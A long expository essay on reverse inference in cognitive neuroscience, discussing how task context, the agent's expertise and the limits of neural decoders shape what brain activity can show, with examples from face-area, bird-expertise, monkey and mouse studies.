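Unlike the three-step argument that Poldrack criticized, this one is valid. The context in its third premise can be broad or narrow. Reading the word "dog" is an instance of reading an alphabetic word, which is an instance of reading. A finding about alphabetic words should therefore apply to "dog", but may not apply to Chinese characters.

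However, the first premise is very strong. It restricts the earlier "only if" claim to context C, but it still requires R to perform F *whenever* R is active there. Few regions will be that reliable even within a narrow context, so in practice Klein's argument becomes a matter of degree, and the researcher still needs an estimate like Hutzler's.

Klein worries more about the third premise, since researchers may be wrong about which contexts there are. Nancy Kanwisher's group found that part of the fusiform gyrus was more active when people saw faces than when they saw houses. They took recognizing faces and recognizing houses to be different tasks, and concluded that the region was specialized for faces. Alumit Ishai and colleagues examined the same contrast, but they thought people recognize faces and houses by the same distributed process, so they took the difference in activity to show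 something about how that process works. The scans alone could not show which group was right, because the two groups disagreed about what their subjects were doing.

Klein suggests testing such assumptions against whole networks of regions. Strictly speaking, a region's function depends on the rest of the active network, and the task is only a stand-in for that context. If two tasks activate distinguishable networks, this supports treating them as different. Klein describes a study in which Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart the patterns in BrainMap results for four supposed components of mental control: selecting a response, inhibiting a response, switching between tasks, and working memory. The classifier did well with most pairs, but task switching was much harder to distinguish from the others. Klein takes this as a reason to consider dropping task switching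 from the list of mental processes. That may be premature, since the researchers discuss several possible reasons for the failure.

### The same stimulus in different tasks

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that keep the stimulus constant and change only what people do with it. Harel, Kravitz and Baker (2014), in *Task context impacts visual object processing differentially across the cortex*, scanned 25 people as they looked at pictures of eight kinds of object, including cows, motorcycles and vases. A cue before each picture indicated which of six tasks to do, and every picture appeared in every task. Three tasks concerned physical properties, such as colour or tilt, and three concerned what the object was, such as whether it was natural or man-made.

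The researchers tested whether the pattern of activity across voxels showed which object a person was looking at. They split each person's data in half. If the motorcycle pattern in one half resembled the motorcycle pattern in the other half more than it resembled the patterns for other objects, the region contained information about the object. They made this comparison within each task and then across tasks, for instance comparing motorcycles in the colour task with motorcycles in the size task.

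| Region | Object information within a task | Object information across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | Yes | Yes, about as much |
| Lateral occipital cortex | Yes | Yes, about as much |
| Posterior fusiform cortex | Yes | Yes, but less |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | Yes, but weaker than in the visual regions | None detected |

A pattern in the posterior fusiform cortex that indicates a motorcycle in one task therefore does so less reliably in another. In the prefrontal cortex, patterns learned in one task could not reliably identify objects in another. The prefrontal result is statistically weaker because that region held less object information to begin with. Noisier data in some tasks cannot easily explain the drop between tasks, because object information within a task was about equally strong in all six.

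The average activity of the early visual cortex changed with the task, and was highest in a task about the fixation point, where people keep their eyes. But its patterns of activity distinguished the objects just as well across tasks as within them. A reverse inference from the average level of activity could therefore fail there while one from the pattern succeeded.

Other studies suggest that these effects are often modest in visual regions. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, most results for the higher visual cortex show that activity changes fairly little with the task compared with how much it differs between types of object. *The Representational Dynamics of Task and Object Processing in Humans* (Hebart, Bankson and colleagues, 2018) combined fMRI with magnetoencephalography, which tracks the brain's magnetic fields millisecond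 by millisecond. It found that the task affected object processing late, by enhancing the features relevant to the task, and had limited impact on the overall pattern.

Those changes can still matter to someone reading content from the signal. *Dynamic categorization rules alter representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports an experiment in which people sorted unfamiliar shapes into categories as the boundary between the categories varied. Patterns in the visual cortex became more distinct for shapes on opposite sides of the relevant boundary, and the change was largest for shapes close to it. A decoder trained on data from one boundary could therefore wrongly estimate how similar two shapes look to someone using another.

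What the parietal and frontal cortex represent depends more heavily on the task. Bracci, Daniels and Op de Beeck (2017), in *Task Context Overrules Object- and Category-Related Representational Content*, chose objects so that an object's category did not predict the action associated with it. People did a task about either actions or categories. Parietal and frontal areas represented whichever property was relevant to the task, although some researchers had expected the parietal cortex to favour information about actions. Irrelevant properties were represented in ventral areas, on the underside of the brain. A parietal pattern that distinguishes objects by how people handle them is therefore poor evidence that the region is devoted to actions, because the person's current task may concern handling.

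The task can also change activity in a region like the reading patch in Klein's example. In *Top-down modulation of ventral occipito-temporal responses during visual word recognition*, Twomey, Kawabata Duncan and colleagues (2011) studied the part of the brain that contains this patch. They used made-up spellings that sound like real words, such as "brane". In one task, people decided whether a letter string was a real word, so the correct answer for such spellings was no. In the other, they decided whether it sounded like a word, so the correct answer was yes. Each task had its own list of strings, so no item was repeated, and the researchers matched the lists for length, letter frequency and other properties. Activity differed between the tasks, and they concluded that information about the sounds or meanings of words must feed back into the region. However, the correct answer also changed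 with the task, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the goal.

### What monkeys do with the same dots

Recordings from single cells, which are far more precise than fMRI, give similar results. The philosophy paper *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember them through a delay. In a recognition task, they then saw another sequence and indicated whether it matched the first. In a recall task, they used eye movements to pick out the two objects in the right order.

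The researchers recorded from prefrontal cells that responded selectively to particular objects. During the delay in the recognition task, cells selective for the second object were much more active than cells selective for the first. In the recall task, the two groups were equally active. The monkey needed to remember both objects in the recognition task to judge whether the sequences matched, but someone who knew only the recall results might conclude from the weak signal for the first object that the monkey had forgotten it.

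In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed macaque monkeys a cloud of randomly moving coloured dots, in which one of two colours and one of two directions of motion were more common. Depending on the context, the monkeys had to report either the main colour or the main direction, so the same dots could require different responses.

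Neuroscience News reported that colour and motion signals converged in the same prefrontal circuit. The brain had therefore not filtered out the irrelevant information before it reached the prefrontal cortex, where the recordings took place. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) later described a prefrontal code for the context, the decision, and both relevant and irrelevant sensory information.

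This makes it risky to infer what a monkey is judging from the sensory information in its prefrontal activity. A researcher who finds a signal for rightward motion can conclude that the dots were probably moving right, but the monkey may have been judging their colour. To tell whether the monkey was judging motion or colour, the researcher needs to know the context, either from the experiment or from the separate context signal in the same recording.

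### Task demands

Chris Baker and Dwight Kravitz, who worked on the six-task experiment, have since helped develop a more general framework. In *Centering cognitive neuroscience on task demands and generalization*, Nau, Schmid and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should start with task demands, meaning what a situation requires of an agent, and leave open which mental processes are involved.

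Task demands arise from the stimuli, the agent's goals and its behaviour together. An experimenter can choose the pictures, instructions and buttons, but cannot set the demands directly or observe them. A small change in one component can change the effect of the others. For example, telling people to judge colour instead of motion affects which parts of a display matter and where people look. The usual experiment varies one component and holds the rest constant, so it cannot detect such interactions.

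Nau and colleagues' main example concerns three supposedly separate processes. In an attention experiment, people prepare for a stimulus before it appears. In a working memory experiment, they hold a stimulus in mind after it has gone, and in a mental imagery experiment, they picture one that isn't there. Psychologists have studied these in largely separate literatures, but all three require people to keep information about an absent stimulus available, and the neural findings overlap. In one study that Nau and colleagues cite, researchers could decode which stimulus a person had in mind from activity in early visual areas during both working memory and imagery. Neurosynth maps for the three terms also share many regions.

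Suppose a researcher finds stimulus-specific activity in the visual cortex during a blank delay and concludes that the person was using working memory. The activity would be just as likely if the person had been imagining the stimulus or preparing to see it, so the Bayes factor for working memory over imagery is close to 1. The researcher has to rely on the task instructions to tell these processes apart. Nau and colleagues go further and conclude that many established distinctions between mental processes have no good support.

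The overlap does not fully justify this further step. The Neurosynth maps they use are forward maps, and some regions are active in many kinds of study. Two processes could also use the same tissue in different ways that fMRI cannot separate. And people may use the same method for different tasks even if the processes are distinct. For example, they may remember a picture by imagining it.

It is also unclear how much a task demand differs from a mental process. Nau and colleagues give "maintaining stimulus information over time" as a shared demand, but the phrase describes working memory equally well. The framework offers more than a new name only if researchers can identify demands without first deciding which process a task engages. Nau and colleagues propose to do this with experiments that vary several components at once. For example, researchers could combine three stimuli, three instructions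 and three kinds of action into 27 conditions, then look for patterns of activity that generalize across them. If a pattern appears whenever people must retain a stimulus, however the instructions describe it, researchers have a reason to group those conditions together.

This is a costly way to run an experiment, though Nau and colleagues argue that it is efficient because the same data can answer many questions. It would also supply what is missing from Hutzler's proposal, namely estimates of how far a finding from one task applies to the next. (They also want much more thorough measurement of behaviour, an argument with a longer history of its own.)

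### What the signal adds when the task is known

One objection is that if researchers must understand the task this well before they can interpret the activity, they may learn nothing more from the activity itself. Lindstrom, for example, could have known without a scanner that his subjects were thinking about a phone. Varoquaux and colleagues raise a related concern about single studies, where the task produces the activity, so inferring a process from that activity "risks merely capturing this task." Their solution was to decode across many studies.

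The objection holds for processes that the task already makes nearly certain. If the prior is 0.95, a Bayes factor of 3.5 raises the probability only to about 0.985. But knowing a task well usually means knowing what someone has to achieve, and there may be several ways to achieve it. A person who has to remember a picture for ten seconds can visualize it or silently repeat its name. Activity in a region that is even moderately selective for one of these processes could help to show which one the person is using.

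In *There and Up Again*, Del Pinal and Nathan (2013) defend reverse inference on these grounds. They think brain imaging is mainly useful for choosing between rival accounts of *how* people do something, and grant that it seldom confirms or refines a description of *what* people do.

They illustrate this with the moral dilemmas that Greene's group used. Most people say you should not push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that will kill five others. But most also say you should hit a switch to divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. The numbers of deaths are the same, but only pushing uses someone directly as a means. Del Pinal and Nathan take this pattern of judgments as given and compare two explanations:

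- On the rule account, people follow a rule to save the most lives, and a second rule against using people as means sometimes blocks it.
- On the emotion account, people follow the same rule to save lives, but negative emotions such as fear or disgust block it when they would have to use someone directly.

In the footbridge case, the rule account predicts extra activity in regions linked to abstract reasoning, while the emotion account predicts it in regions linked to negative emotion. Greene's group found more activity in supposed emotion regions in footbridge-like cases, and more activity in regions linked to working memory and mental control in switch-like cases. Del Pinal and Nathan conclude that the results favour the emotion account.

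This answers the objection in principle, because nobody could have predicted the result from the instructions, but it is less convincing as evidence about moral judgment. Del Pinal and Nathan acknowledge that the rule account allows for emotion as a side effect, so emotional activity would be unsurprising on either account. The labels on the regions are also open to doubt. Two of the three emotion regions they name are the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate, and Klein points out that the same or neighbouring areas are commonly active when people imagine themselves in someone else's position. The difference between the dilemmas could then reflect how much of this imagining each one prompts. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a more recent critique of Greene's theory, repeats Klein's verdict that the imaging data are "an extremely weak test" of it.

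The better evidence for the emotion account comes from studies other than the brain scans, as Del Pinal and Nathan partly recognize. People were more willing to push the man after an experimenter put them in a good mood. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, or with a form of dementia that blunts emotion but spares abstract reasoning, were also unusually likely to approve of pushing him. These findings bear on whether emotion causes the usual answer, which the scans of healthy people could not show.

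Researchers can sometimes avoid labelling regions by using forward inference in Henson's narrower sense. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* explains that if one theory holds that two tasks engage the same processes, and another holds that they differ in at least one, then different patterns of activity in the two tasks support the second theory. The researcher needs to assume only that, within the comparison, the same process does not occur in different regions. But both theories may be wrong, and a difference only in the amount of activity is weak evidence that the processes differ. If a second language activates a frontal region more than a first, for example, people may process its grammar differently, or they may process it the same way but less efficiently.

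Even detailed recordings from a well-understood task can be consistent with more than one mechanism. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted mathematical models to the activity of monkeys' prefrontal neurons as the animals selected and combined sensory information according to context. A model in which context changes how the prefrontal neurons interact fitted the recordings as well as one in which context slightly changes the signals that reach them. The second model also specifies how much attention would have to alter activity in the sensory areas that supply those signals, so recordings from those areas could test it.

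## How the agent's expertise changes what activity means

Experimenters choose the stimuli and the instructions, but not what people have already learned. Suppose two people in scanners look at pictures of small brown birds and are told to press a button whenever the same picture appears twice in a row. One has watched birds for twenty years and recognizes each species without trying, while the other doesn't recognize any of them. The two are doing different things, even though they have the same stimuli and instructions and perhaps the same score.

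Two agents with different training can do different things in the same experiment, so the same activity can support different conclusions about them. Every probability in the equation from the previous section depends on the agent's training as well as on the task. Before the scan, "this person is recognizing a song sparrow" is quite likely for the birdwatcher and very unlikely for someone who has never learned what a song sparrow looks like. The Bayes factor may also differ if training changes how the region responds.

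### The fusiform face area

The longest dispute about expertise concerns the fusiform face area (FFA), the face-selective part of the fusiform gyrus that Kanwisher's group identified. In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher and Yovel (2006) argue that it is specialized for perceiving faces, so strong activity there would be evidence of a particular content, a face. In *FFA*, Tarr and Gauthier (2000) suggested that the initials should stand for "flexible fusiform area". They think the region tells apart similar members of a category, a process that becomes automatic with expertise, which nearly everyone has with faces but few people have with birds.

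Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues first tested this idea by training five adult novices to recognize "greebles", invented objects that belong to families and differ individually in the shape of their smaller parts. Training continued until the novices could recognize an individual greeble as quickly as its family, and their average response time fell from 1,150 to 450 milliseconds. The researchers scanned them before, during and after training, always using greebles they had not seen before. They compared brain activity for upright and upside-down greebles, because training should help less with upside-down ones. At first, the difference between upright and upside-down was much larger for faces than for greebles. By the end, the gap between faces and greebles in the right middle fusiform gyrus had shrunk sevenfold.

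The researchers then scanned 11 car experts and 8 bird experts, with about 20 years of experience on average. Everyone saw the same pictures of faces, cars, birds and common objects. In the right FFA, car experts responded relatively more to cars and bird experts relatively more to birds. This comparison between groups matters because birds produced more activity than cars overall. The expertise effect was about a third of the difference between faces and common objects, and faces still produced the strongest response.

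Such an effect can change a reverse inference considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region is strongly active on 90% of trials with a face. On trials with a car, it is strongly active 20% of the time in a novice and 45% of the time in a car expert. If a face and a car are equally likely, strong activity makes a face 82% likely in the novice but only 67% likely in the expert.

Kanwisher and Yovel doubted both experiments. Greebles resemble faces or bodies, so they are a poor test of whether the FFA responds to anything else. Gauthier's group also measured activity in a square more than a centimetre wide, which must have included neighbouring tissue. In three later studies, people trained for many hours on objects that did not resemble faces or bodies. None found a significant increase in the FFA, but all three found one in a nearby region that responds to object shape in general.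 For cars and birds, one study replicated the effect, one found only a marginal trend and one found no effect.

After brain damage, a patient known as CK had severe trouble recognizing objects but recognized faces normally. CK had collected toy soldiers and could no longer tell them apart. This is hard to reconcile with the expertise account, because damage to a mechanism shared by faces and toy soldiers should have impaired recognition of both.

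In *Beyond Shape*, Wong, Palmeri and colleagues (2009) trained two groups of people on the same invented objects, called Ziggerins. One group learned to recognize individual Ziggerins, and the other learned to sort them into broad categories. Activity in a region of the right fusiform gyrus increased after the training on individuals. Since both groups trained on the same objects, the difference in activity must come from what people learned to do with the objects rather than from how the objects look.

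High-resolution scans have also made it less likely that the effect comes from neighbouring tissue. McGugin, Gatenby and colleagues (2012), in *High-resolution imaging of expertise reveals reliable object selectivity*, scanned 25 adults using voxels 1.25 mm wide and separately tested how well they could match car models. People who did better on the test had stronger responses to cars, compared with animals, even in the voxels most selective for faces. A second experiment with 26 new people also linked car expertise to the region's selectivity for cars. But some cells within a voxel could still be responding to faces and others to cars.

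The failed replications still needed an explanation. In *P-curving the fusiform face area*, Burns, Arnold and Bukach (2019) examined the statistically significant p-values from the published expertise studies. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Real effects tend to produce more very small p-values than selective reporting of chance results does. Burns and colleagues concluded that the effect in the right FFA is real and that publication bias does not explain it. Their method can't show why the effect occurs, and a real effect can still be too small to tell us much about one person.

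Expertise therefore seems likely to raise the region's response to some objects other than faces. It is less clear how much the response rises, and whether the region does the same thing with a car as with a face. Tarr and Gauthier's process label may be too broad, because Kanwisher and Yovel also matched face and house discrimination tasks for difficulty and found that faces produced about three times the response that houses did.

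### Telling one bird from another

Most of this research measures how strongly a region responds to a whole category, such as cars. But the neuroscientist Hans Op de Beeck points out that everyone can recognize a bird, and that birdwatchers differ from other people in knowing its species. He describes an experiment on that ability, led by Stefanie Duyck and Farah Martens, in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's interview *Turning to Ornithology to Understand the Neural Basis of Expertise* (2021).

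Researchers scanned ornithologists and non-experts as they distinguished between 24 types of bird in different positions, then examined which birds produced similar patterns of activity. The set included species whose males are much more colourful than their females. An expert knows that the male and female belong to the same species, but the difference in appearance would confuse a non-expert.

The patterns contained information about differences between birds, even though all birds look somewhat alike and activate the same regions. The experts' representations were more refined than the novices' and varied less from person to person. The groups differed most in the prefrontal cortex. The review *Beyond perceptual expertise* likewise concludes from other studies that expertise affects areas well beyond the FFA, including parietal and prefrontal areas.

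Suppose a bright male bird and a dull female of the same species produce similar patterns in someone's prefrontal cortex. If that person is an ornithologist, knowledge of the species is a plausible explanation. In a novice, the similarity probably has another cause, such as the birds' shared shape or posture.

### Four weeks in the life of a mouse

When researchers compare experts with novices, they can't be sure that learning caused any difference they find. People whose visual system is already good at distinguishing cars may be more likely to take up cars as a hobby. Following the same individuals as they learn helps address this problem, and Anne Churchland's laboratory did this with mice.

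In *Excitatory and Inhibitory Subnetworks Are Equally Selective during Decision-Making*, Najafi, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in the posterior parietal cortex of mice, throughout their training on a decision task. The published data come from four mice. Each mouse heard clicks and saw flashes at the same time, and had to report whether they came at a high or low rate. It licked a middle spout to start the trial, then one side spout for "high" or the other for "low", and got a reward if it was right.

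The mice took about four weeks to learn the task. According to SciTechDaily's *Neural Activity Differences Between an Expert's Brain and a Novice's* (2019), which carried the laboratory's press release, a novice mouse's neurons responded only around the time it chose. As the mouse improved, they responded much earlier and differed more strongly between the two choices. The researchers trained a decoder to predict the coming choice from the activity of all the neurons, and it eventually reached about 90% accuracy. The change affected both excitatory neurons, which promote activity in other cells, and inhibitory neurons, which reduce it.

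Churchland said the researchers could "kind of read the animal's mind". They could predict from neural activity which spout the mouse would lick. A trained mouse is usually right, so a high rate, a judgment that the rate is high and a plan to lick the "high" spout nearly always occur together. Successful prediction does not by itself show which of these the activity reflects. The experimenters could call the activity a decision about rate only because they had designed the task and knew what each spout stood for.

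The novice's activity is also easy to misread. If early activity doesn't predict the lick in week one, the mouse may not be attending, or it may be attending closely but not yet know what the spouts are for. If the same happens in week four, a lapse of attention is the more plausible explanation.

Chia, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of cortical network motifs for short-term memory during learning*, found a similar change in mice. As the mice learned to delay their response, a subnetwork of parietal and motor neurons with a shared code for the choice emerged. Suppressing the parietal cortex disrupted the choice signal in the motor area and made the mice perform worse, so parietal activity probably contributed to the behaviour.

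### What the interpreter has to know

The expertise discussed so far belongs to the agent, the person or animal whose activity researchers record. The interpreter's expertise is what the researcher knows about the task. In Op de Beeck's experiment, both the ornithologists and the researchers had to know that two birds of different colours were the same species. Without that knowledge, the researchers would have had no reason to compare the two activity patterns, and might have dismissed their similarity as noise.

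Chess separates the two kinds of expertise more clearly. Merim Bilalić and colleagues compared chess experts with novices, and McGugin and colleagues cite that study as evidence that the FFA also responds to chess boards in chess experts. Suppose an observer who doesn't know chess records a strong player's brain activity and every move over many games.

In one of these games, White has a knight on d5. Black, the player in the scanner, has a king on e8 and a rook on a8, and no piece guards the empty square c7. White threatens a fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once. If the knight jumps to c7, it will attack both king and rook, and Black will have to save the king and lose the rook. Black sees this and moves a bishop to d6 to guard c7.

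The observer notices that a certain pattern of activity often comes before a bishop move to d6. The correlation is real and may help predict the next move. But Black could also have stopped the fork by moving the king to d7 or the rook to c8, and in other games the pattern comes before moves like these. Bishops also go to d6 for many reasons unrelated to forks, and then the pattern is absent. To the observer, the pattern looks like an unreliable signal for bishop moves. Someone who knows chess could sort the positions by whether White was threatening a fork, and might find that this closely matches whether the pattern was present.

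Even then, "sees the threat of a fork" would be only one hypothesis. The pattern might reflect an enemy knight near the king, or a general sense of danger. Someone who plays chess could test these alternatives with a position in which the knight is still on d5 but a black bishop already guards c7, and with forks by pawns and queens. A strong player may consider the fork and reject it even when c7 is guarded, so the results would need careful interpretation. A beginner could also make the same move in the same position, bishop to d6, just to bring the bishop into play, without noticing the fork.

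The argument has two parts, the first about the agent and the second about the interpreter:

1. How strongly activity supports a conclusion depends on which processes and contents are likely in that agent, and on how often the activity occurs with and without each of them.
2. Even when the stimulus and instructions are fixed, these probabilities depend on what the agent has learned.
3. So the same activity can support different conclusions about agents with different training.
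4. To justify a label for the activity, an interpreter must be able to distinguish the situations in which the label would be correct from those in which it would not.
5. For a label such as "sees the threat of a fork", distinguishing these situations takes knowledge of the game.
6. So an interpreter without that knowledge cannot justify the label, however well the activity predicts the moves.

The fifth premise is the easiest to challenge. The observer could ask the player, who might say "I saw the fork coming", or could have a chess program mark every position that contains a fork threat. Either would supply good labels. But the observer would be borrowing someone else's knowledge of chess, and would still depend on it to judge whether a new position was a fair test. The observer could also work out the rules by studying thousands of games, and perhaps discover forks in the process. That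 would be a slow way of learning chess, so the premise survives. It rules out interpreting the activity without knowledge of the game, but it does not require the interpreter to be a good player. (Researchers who have found chess concepts inside the program AlphaZero also relied on human knowledge of the game.)

### How much do people have in common?

One objection is that brains are too similar for individual training to matter much. Kanwisher and Yovel can locate the FFA in almost every normal person with a short scan. The FFA may not depend on sight, either. In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, blind volunteers learned to recognize faces converted into sound, and their left FFA then responded to those sounds. They had also trained on houses and shapes, so training alone does not easily explain a special response to faces.

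This is good evidence for shared organization, but shared organization is hard to separate from shared learning. Op de Beeck notes that nearly everyone becomes an expert in recognizing faces and in reading, so it is hard or impossible to find a control group without that expertise. Inferring faces from FFA activity may therefore work across people partly because they have all had the same practice.

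Reading is a useful case because some people never learn to read. McGugin and colleagues cite work by Stanislas Dehaene and others in which learning to read competed with the response to faces. A region's response to faces can therefore depend on whether a person has learned a different skill.

The objection limits the first part of the argument. Neurosynth could usually distinguish working memory from pain in people whose data were new to it, so conclusions that broad can apply across people. Even in car experts, faces produce at least twice the response that cars do. Shared organization helps less with finer conclusions, such as which species a birdwatcher has recognized, and researchers often fit decoders to one person at a time.

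### Attention and effort

A second objection is that experts may pay more attention to things that interest them, which would increase activity in the region without changing what the region represents.

A result from Gauthier's car and bird study supports this objection. People saw the same kinds of pictures in two tasks, watching for a repeated picture in one and a repeated location in the other. In the location task, people's skill with birds relative to cars predicted how strongly their right FFA responded to birds relative to cars, with correlations of 0.75 among car experts and 0.82 among bird experts. In the picture task, the correlations were close to zero. Kanwisher and Yovel consider this the opposite of what should happen, since expertise ought to matter most when people have to tell the objects apart. They suggest that the picture task makes everyone look closely, whereas in the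 location task only the experts do, out of interest.

Gauthier's group gave a similar explanation. The picture task requires everyone to distinguish the items, while in the location task only experts do so automatically. The correlations come from only 12 people and don't show which explanation is right. But on both accounts, experts do something in the location task that novices don't, despite having the same instructions. Even if attention explains the whole effect, the first part of the argument still holds.

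The objection is stronger against claims about content, because a larger response to cars need not mean that the region represents cars differently. McGugin and colleagues reply that attention should increase activity at least as much in neighbouring areas that respond to objects, but the effect was confined to a small patch around the peak of face selectivity and had disappeared 8 to 10 mm away. They add that skill with planes predicted the right FFA's response to planes about as strongly as skill with cars predicted its response to cars, although only 3 of the 25 people claimed above-average expertise with planes. In *Cortical Thickness in Fusiform Face Area Predicts Face and Object Recognition Performance*, McGugin, Van Gulick and Gauthier (2015) linked recognition skill to the thickness of the cortex in the FFA, which doesn't change with what someone attends to during a scan.

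Another experiment tested 26 people who varied in their skill with cars. Part of the right FFA still showed an expertise effect when a harder task required attention to two categories at once. But people who were better with cars also had stronger responses to sofas, which have roughly the same overall shape as cars, even though they were no better at telling sofas apart. Interest in cars cannot easily explain the response to sofas, and the response did not indicate skill at recognizing them. It would therefore be a mistake to infer skilled recognition from the activity alone, even in an expert.

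Low activity may reflect low effort, either because an expert finds the task easy or because a novice has given up. The researcher would have to look at the person's performance to tell which.

Patterns that distinguish items within a category are harder to explain by a general increase in attention. Closer attention might make every bird's pattern clearer, but it would not make a bright male's pattern resemble that of a dull female of the same species. Attention to particular features could do that, if ornithologists have learned to look at bill shape and ignore colour. In that case, what they attend to is part of their expertise.

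## Information that can be decoded and information that is used

Churchland's laboratory could predict a mouse's lick because it combined the activity of hundreds of neurons in a decoder, a statistical model trained to predict a stimulus, task or state from brain activity. With a decoder, researchers can make much more accurate reverse inferences than by looking up what a region usually does. But a successful decoder shows only that researchers can get information out of the activity. It is harder to determine whether the brain uses that information.

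### How a decoder works

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the method with an imaginary fMRI experiment in which people look at striped patches that tilt one way or the other. The researchers would proceed roughly as follows:

1. They record brain activity on many trials and label each trial with the tilt they showed.
2. They choose a set of voxels, for example in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex. Each trial becomes a list of numbers, one per voxel.
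3. They give most of the labelled trials to a classifier, an algorithm that searches for a rule to separate the two kinds of list.
4. They apply the rule to the trials they held back and count how many labels it gets right.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, holding back different trials each time, and check whether the average score is better than chance. With two equally common tilts, chance is 50%.

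A classifier has to be tested on trials held back from training, because with thousands of voxels and a few dozen trials, it can nearly always find a rule that fits its training data, including the noise.

Most classifiers in this field are linear. They give each voxel a weight, multiply its activity by that weight and add up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x is a voxel's activity, w is its weight and b is a constant. A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. Suppose two voxels have activity of 3 and 1 for a left tilt, and 1 and 3 for a right tilt. The average is 2 in both cases, so the region's overall activity doesn't distinguish the tilts. With weights of 1 and −1 and b set to 0, the scores are 2 for left and −2 for right, so the sign of the score identifies the tilt.

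A pattern of activity across a brain region can therefore be selective even when the region's average activity is not. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which James Haxby's group identified faces from patterns in the ventral visual cortex even after leaving out the fusiform face area.

Decoders can also work on people they were not trained on. Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson (2009), in *Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States*, trained classifiers on some people's scans and used them to identify the mental states of others. The classifiers were right 80% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. If the eight possible answers were equally likely and the errors were spread evenly among them, each answer would have a Bayes factor of 28, compared with 2.3 for inferring language from activity in a 20 mm cube around Broca's area.

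But *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* points out that the decoder may have detected experimental protocols rather than mental processes, because its training and test scans came from the same eight studies. If one study used pictures and another used spoken words, for instance, a decoder could tell them apart without any information about reasoning or memory. Varoquaux and colleagues' work and the later *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* avoid this problem by testing on held-out studies.

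### From "decodable" to "represented"

Researchers often go further and treat the ability to decode information from patterns of neural activity as strong evidence that those patterns represent it. Ritchie and colleagues call this the decoder's dictum. *Canonical template tracking*, a paper on decoding methods, applies the dictum when it describes above-chance decoding as informative about the content of brain representations.

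By a representation, Ritchie and colleagues mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. Information that the brain never uses is therefore not represented, however easily a researcher can decode it. They reconstruct the case for the dictum along these lines:

1. If a classifier can distinguish two conditions from patterns of activity, those patterns contain information about the conditions.
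2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be a way to decode it.
3. A pattern represents the information it carries if that information is in a form that the rest of the brain can use.
4. Neurons can plausibly combine their inputs in a weighted sum, as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can extract some information, the brain can use it.
5. So decodable information is good evidence of what a pattern represents.

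The third premise is needed because of cases like the retina. Retinal cells carry all the information available to the visual system, so a powerful enough decoder could in principle recognize your friend's face from their activity. But nobody concludes from this that the retina represents your friend. Similarly, researchers distrust powerful nonlinear classifiers because they can extract information that the brain itself could not.

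Ritchie and colleagues reject the fourth premise. A linear classifier may combine its inputs in the same general way as a neuron, but it can use any weights that separate the conditions, and the brain may use different weights or not use the information at all. In an fMRI study, the inputs also differ, because the classifier receives blood oxygen readings from a few hundred voxels, which no neuron receives.

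They support this with the tilted stripes. Neurons in V1 that prefer the same tilt sit together in columns, but a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve these columns. Classifiers can decode tilt from V1 anyway, and nobody is sure why. Voxels may happen to sample slightly more of some columns than others, the visual map in V1 may favour certain tilts at certain places, or the edges of the striped patch may produce different responses for different tilts. V1 certainly represents tilt, but the classifier may be relying on something else.

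Most cells in the motion area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half of those in V1. But when one group decoded motion from fMRI, accuracy was 86% in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly suggest that V1 is more specialized for motion. Decoding can also fail when the information is there. In macaques, individual cells in the anterior face patches strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but an fMRI decoder could not identify the face.

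The dictum fails for the same reason as the simplest reverse inferences. Decoding often succeeds whether or not a region uses the information, so the Bayes factor may be close to 1. Decodability can still support a claim about representation alongside other evidence, as Ritchie and colleagues accept. Many of their examples depend on the coarseness of fMRI. Recording from individual neurons removes the problem of voxels, but a classifier can still use the neurons in a way that the brain does not.

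### Linking the pattern to behaviour

In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) distinguish between information that an experimenter can decode from brain activity and information that the rest of the cortex uses. One way to look for the second kind is to check whether the pattern of activity changes when people make mistakes.

In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) used fMRI to scan people while they judged shapes. They could decode a shape's category from both the retinotopic cortex, which contains maps of the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to objects. The category pattern was stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones in the lateral occipital cortex, but not in the retinotopic cortex. They concluded that only the lateral occipital pattern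 was used in people's answers.

This is reasonable evidence about which pattern is closer to the decision, but doesn't show that the retinotopic information went unused. The lateral occipital cortex gets much of its input from earlier visual areas. If an error arises between the two, the earlier pattern will be equally good on correct and incorrect trials even though every correct answer depends on it. The lateral occipital result could also have another cause, such as lapses of attention that weaken the pattern and independently cause mistakes.

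Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested a more specific prediction. If the brain classifies objects with a boundary like the classifier's, objects far from the boundary should be clear cases that people categorize quickly, and objects close to it should take longer. The researchers used two existing fMRI datasets. In each, 15 people had viewed pictures (92 in one dataset, 118 in the other) while doing an unrelated task. For each distinction, such as animate or inanimate, 50 other people categorized the same pictures online as fast as they could. The researchers then moved a small window through the brain data, trained a classifier at each position, and compared the pictures' distances from its boundary with the reaction times.

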